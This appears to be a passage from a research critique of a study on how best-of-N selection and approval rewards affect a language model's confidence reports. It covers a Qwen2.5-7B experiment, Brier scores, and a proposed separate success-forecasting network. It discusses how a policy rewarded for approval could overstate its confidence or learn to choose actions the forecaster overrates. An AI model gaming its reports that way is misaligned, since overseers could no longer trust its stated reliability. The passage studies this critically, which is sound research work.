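Another claim is that best-of-N makes the confidence reports of approved responses worse. This requires that, among those responses, the selecting score never falls as stated confidence rises; a positive correlation isn't enough. The main experiment's selection rule broke this condition in 64% of the relevant cases. A repeat with a rule that met the condition again supported all five of the study's hypotheses, but the design guaranteed one of those results.

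That experiment tested Qwen2.5-7B on 100 tasks and measured the model's confidence as the average probability of the words in its answer. With no reward for approval, choosing the best of 32 answers improved the Brier score from about 0.55 to 0.27. Adding a large reward for approval worsened the score to about 0.39, which is still better than without selection. We can't infer from this that selection improves calibration in ordinary use, because the selection rule had access to the correct answers and could pick responses whose confidence happened to match their correctness.

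Lovén and colleagues suggest having a separate network, trained only to forecast success, do the reporting. This removes the incentive to overestimate, but the proof assumes that the network has access to the true chance of success. A learned network makes errors, and a policy rewarded for approval could learn to choose the actions that the network overrates.
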